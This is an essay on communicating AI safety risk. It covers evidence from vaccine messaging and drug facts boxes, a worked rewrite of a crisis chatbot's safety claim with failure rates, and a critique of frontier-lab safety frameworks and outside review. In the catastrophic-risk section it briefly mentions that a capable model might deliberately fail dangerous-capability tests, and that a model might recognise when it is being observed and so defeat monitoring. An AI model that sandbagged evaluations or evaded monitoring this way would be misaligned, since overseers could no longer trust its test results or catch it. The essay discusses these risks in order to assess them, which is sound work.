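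A warning that deters people from using a chatbot may help or harm them, depending on what alternatives they have. Someone in crisis who phones a helpline instead is probably better off, but someone who ends up talking to nobody may be worse off. The developer can't settle this by choosing kinder words.

Another vaccine trial tested the word "safe" more directly. According to The Communication Initiative, researchers randomly assigned 2,928 UK adults in April 2021 to read one of three messages. One, adapted from the National Health Service's website, encouraged vaccination and called the vaccines simply safe and effective. A balanced message treated vaccination as a personal choice and gave the vaccines' effectiveness, the frequency of side effects and the remaining uncertainties. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reports that the balanced message was no less trusted, and that people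 with neutral or negative views of the vaccine, whom a safety claim most needs to reach, found it slightly more trustworthy.

Stressing uncertainty can also mislead. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its wording on vaccines to emphasise uncertainty. The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) describes an experiment based on that change. Nautilus reports that the new wording made people less willing to be vaccinated than a statement of the scientific consensus did, whatever their politics. Expressing heavy doubt despite strong evidence is as badly calibrated as making an absolute promise on weak evidence. A robotaxi company with 271 million driverless miles shouldn't describe its injury record with as much uncertainty as if it had driven only 500,000.

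### Drug facts boxes

Drug advertising has many of the same problems as AI advertising. An advertisement for Lipitor, a cholesterol drug, claimed that it "cuts the risk of stroke by nearly half". Over four years the risk fell by 1.3 percentage points, from 2.8% to 1.5%. Both descriptions are accurate, but a patient who sees only "nearly half" can't tell that about 97% of people like her would avoid a stroke without the drug.

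*The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) proposed a one-page summary with a table of how often each benefit and harm occurs with and without the drug. In a randomised trial with 231 people, 68% of those who saw advertisements with the box chose the objectively better of two heartburn drugs, compared with 31% of those who saw ordinary advertisements. In a companion trial, participants judged how much a drug reduced heart attacks. Dartmouth Medicine reports that 72% of those with the box answered correctly, compared with 9% of those without it. Of those without the box, 65% overestimated the benefit at least tenfold.

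These effects are very large, partly because the ordinary advertisements left out the numbers. The trials are good evidence for publishing the figures, but they can't show how much the table itself helped. Schwartz and Woloshin founded a company, Informulary, and owned shares in it.

In *Risk communication in tables versus text*, Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020) isolated the effect of using a table. They gave 2,305 UK adults the same facts about antibiotics for ear infections or about flu vaccination, either as a table or as paragraphs, and asked 12 questions. People given the table answered 79.6% of the questions correctly, and people given paragraphs 69.7%, a difference of 0.39 standard deviations. The table helped people at every level of education and numeracy. It didn't change which treatment they would recommend or how much they trusted the information. McDowell worked at a research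 centre that publishes fact boxes, but the team registered its methods and analysis in advance, which limits the room for bias.

Six weeks later, without the summary in front of them, the two groups answered 29.8% and 27.7% of the questions correctly. People forget most of a risk statement whatever its format, so a developer should show it both at sign-up and when someone is about to rely on the system.

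Readers can mistake the denominator of a risk figure for the sample size. The summaries gave outcomes "out of 100" or "out of 1,000" people, and about 8% of participants who left a comment raised the sample size, often because they thought researchers had studied only that many people, when the real studies were larger. A statement that a chatbot fails in "2 of every 10,000 conversations" should therefore give the number of test conversations separately. Brick and colleagues also advise against the "1 in 5,000" style, which people understand poorly.

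A short explanation can matter as much as a number. In a trial with 2,944 people, Schwartz and Woloshin tested a brief note explaining that little is known about the safety of new drugs. Among people who saw the note, 53% chose an older drug over an equally effective new one, compared with 34% of those who didn't. AI developers could include a similar note when they release a new model: "We released this version three weeks ago, so rare failures may not have appeared yet."

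Good evidence for a format doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. The US Food and Drug Administration had doubted whether consumers could understand the data, and in 2013 it wanted at least three more years to decide about the boxes. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, which Woloshin co-wrote, was still arguing for side-by-side data in 2026.

### Rewriting "Our chatbot is safe for people in crisis"

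Suppose a developer runs 20,000 test conversations in which simulated users talk about suicide or self-harm, and the chatbot gives a dangerous reply in four of them. The failure rate is 0.02%, with a 95% interval of about 0.005% to 0.05%. If the tests resemble real use and the chatbot holds 5 million such conversations a year, the developer should expect a dangerous reply in about 1,000 of them, and plausibly in anywhere from 270 to 2,560.

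The original sentence fails most of Grice's maxims. It gives too little information because it has no rate. The developer has evidence that it is false in the everyday sense of "safe", and it is unclear because "safe" has two meanings.

Suppose also that 2,000 of the test conversations ran to more than 50 messages, and that three of the four failures happened in those. The failure rate in long conversations is then 0.15%, about 27 times the rate in shorter ones. Chance is a poor explanation, because if length didn't affect the failure rate, three or more of the four failures would fall in that tenth of the conversations only about 0.4% of the time. Users need to know about this difference more than they need to know the average rate.

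A version for users could appear on the screen where they start a conversation:

> If you might hurt yourself, contact a crisis line or the emergency services now. This chatbot can talk with you and help you find support, but it sometimes gives dangerous replies. We tested it in 20,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm. It gave dangerous replies in about 2 of every 10,000, and the true figure could be as high as 5. This happened much more often in long conversations, so please don't rely on it for hours at a time.

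The advice comes first because someone in crisis may read only one sentence. The figures could reasonably move to a page for parents and people choosing an app in advance, since a person in distress can hardly weigh a rate. Nobody appears to have tested a message like this on people at risk, and the developer should work with clinicians to do so before using it.

A regulator needs all nine parts, and the experiments on facts boxes favour a table:

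| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Harm | A reply that encourages self-harm, describes a method, or fails to direct someone in immediate danger to help |
| Rate and range | 4 failures in 20,000 test conversations: 0.02% (95% interval 0.005% to 0.05%) |
| Exposure | We expect 5 million such conversations a year, so about 1,000 failures, plausibly 270 to 2,560, if tests resemble use |
| Tested conditions | Simulated adults writing in English to the current version; 10% of conversations exceeded 50 messages |
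| Comparator | None. We have not put human counsellors or other chatbots through this test |
| Known failures | 3 of the 4 occurred in the 2,000 long conversations: 0.15% (95% interval 0.03% to 0.44%) |
| Outside checks | Clinicians whom we do not employ read every conversation |
| Advice | We show a crisis line number from the first message and suggest ending long conversations |
| Expiry | We will withdraw these figures when we change the model, or if a repeat of the test finds 13 or more failures |

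The threshold is 13 because, if the failure rate hadn't changed, 13 or more of the 17 failures across two equal tests would fall in the second test only about 2.5% of the time. A developer that commits to such a threshold in advance can't explain away a bad result afterwards.

Having clinicians read every conversation is expensive but feasible. At five minutes each, 20,000 conversations would take one person about a year. The obvious way to save money is to let software grade the replies and have clinicians check 1,000 of the conversations it passed. Even if they found no missed failures, by the rule of three the software could still be missing failures in up to 0.3% of the conversations it passes, or about 60 in the whole test. The interval of 0.005% to 0.05% would then be far too narrow.

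The interval also accounts only for random variation, not for differences between the test and real use. If half of real conversations are long, compared with a tenth in the test, the expected number of failures rises from 1,000 to about 3,900, well outside the stated range. Every version that projects the number of failures therefore needs to include the words "if tests resemble use."

Journalists will probably shorten whatever they receive, so their version has to survive editing:

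> In 20,000 test conversations about suicide and self-harm, our chatbot gave four dangerous replies. If real conversations go the same way, we would expect about 1,000 dangerous replies a year in 5 million conversations, though the number could plausibly be from 270 to 2,560. Long conversations went wrong far more often than short ones. We don't know how many people would be harmed as a result, or whether a crisis line would do better.

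Giving both the rate and the count makes two misleading headlines less likely. "Chatbot handles 99.98% of crises safely" omits the 1,000 projected failures, while "Chatbot fails 1,000 suicidal people" reports the projection as something that has already happened and counts conversations as people. Neither headline shows the risk to heavy users, which is about 0.4% over 20 conversations at the average rate.

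### Catastrophic risk, where nobody can count failures

The crisis chatbot is a fairly easy case because the developer can count its failures. Companies that build the most capable models also have to describe the risk of harms that have never happened, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Most publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangers they will test for and what they will do if they find them. A risk report then gives the company's judgement about a particular model and the evidence for that judgement.

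Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, reviewed five frameworks dated between December 2023 and March 2025. They were writing in a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and they believe that building superintelligence with today's understanding would most likely end in disaster. Their main complaint is that none of the five companies stated how much residual risk it would accept or how it would estimate that risk. They also object to the wording:

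| Framework | Wording | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Its basic safeguards are "appropriate for all of our current models" | Whether the tests missed a dangerous ability |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | It tests against "the 'worst case' scenario we know of" | Scenarios that nobody there has thought of |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | It looks for "the main foreseeable paths" to severe harm | Paths that nobody foresaw |

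Collman and colleagues would add "we believe" to Anthropic's sentence. This seems minor, because readers know that a company's document gives the company's opinion. OpenAI's "we know of" and Google DeepMind's "foreseeable" are better than they look, because in both the company admits a limit. A problem arises if the company or its readers later treat "no known path to catastrophe" as "no path".

The criticism of the tests themselves is much stronger. A test in which a model fails to do something dangerous shows only that it failed with those prompts and tools. Someone else may later get it to succeed with better prompts or further training, and a capable model might fail on purpose. The rule of three doesn't help here because it assumes that the test conversations are a fair sample of future ones, and a thousand failed attempts to make a model design a weapon don't represent what a determined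 expert will try next year.

When a risk report calls the chance of catastrophe "very low", that judgement has to be based on argument rather than a count of past events. Suppose the developer argues that the model lacks the skill to cause the harm and that monitoring would catch it if it tried, and each argument has a 5% chance of being wrong. If they fail independently, the chance that both are wrong is 0.25%. If a single weakness would defeat both, such as the model recognising when it is being observed, the chance could be as high as 5%. "Very low" might describe either figure, and van der Bles and colleagues cite a large body of research showing that people interpret words such as "unlikely" very differently. The developer should at least give the range it has in mind and explain whether its arguments share a weakness.

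Collman and colleagues want numbers for every source of risk, including those nobody has identified. They point out that NASA often publishes both its estimated chance of catastrophic failure and the level of risk at which it would stop. Anthropic's framework also required a compelling case that the threats it wasn't evaluating posed no substantial risk, but it left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because the danger wasn't well enough understood. Collman and colleagues credit the company for admitting the gap, but they are right that poor understanding of a danger is not evidence that it is small.

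The developers have a reasonable case too. Spacecraft engineers can test components and study past flights, but an estimate for an unprecedented AI catastrophe may be little more than a guess. Given Feakins and colleagues' doubts about quantitative methods, readers could trust a published figure of 0.3% more than it deserves, and critics would attack any figure. Publishing full details of a dangerous test could also help an attacker. A framework is mainly a plan for action, so the estimates may belong in each model's risk report instead. Collman and colleagues partly concede this when they write that the framework itself needn't contain the numbers.

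These are good reasons to label a number as a judgement and give it a wide range, but not to leave it out. "Between 0.1% and 5%, based on our staff's judgement and not on measured failures" is less impressive than "very low", but much harder to misread. Critics would dispute the figure, and Collman and colleagues want them to, because outsiders could then help correct it. Collman and colleagues are less convincing when they attribute the missing numbers to commercial pressure to hide recklessness. That pressure exists, but honest doubt about the methods would also lead people to leave the numbers out.

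Unidentified risks are the hardest to quantify. Collman and colleagues describe how the petroleum industry distinguishes risks that a company has formally recorded from those it hasn't, and investigates incidents and near misses partly to record more of the latter. An AI developer could publish the share of its past incidents that its list of anticipated dangers did not cover. If the list did not cover three of the last ten incidents, the statement "we have addressed the main foreseeable paths" would be much less reassuring than it sounds.

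All five frameworks are more than a year and a half old, so some of the gaps may have closed. The outside evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview are one sign of progress, though key parts of Anthropic's risk report on it remained redacted. Where a company has good reason to redact, an outside reviewer such as METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, can read the redacted evidence and say publicly whether it supports the conclusion.

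The value of such a review depends on what the reviewer may publish. The review should state what the reviewer saw, what the company withheld, whether the company could change or block the text, and where the reviewer disagrees. Internal approval is no substitute for this. Google DeepMind's framework required "the appropriate corporate governance body" to judge a model's safety case adequate before general release. This is a sensible control, but the company is still checking its own work.

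If a company can choose which reviews to publish, a favourable one can be nearly worthless. Suppose a competent reviewer approves 90% of sound risk reports and 30% of unsound ones. A single favourable review then triples the odds that the report is sound. But if the company quietly asks five such reviewers and publishes only the best result, an unsound report will get at least one approval 83% of the time and a sound one almost always, so the published approval is very weak evidence. A risk report should therefore name every outside reviewer the company asked, including any whose conclusions it didn't publish.
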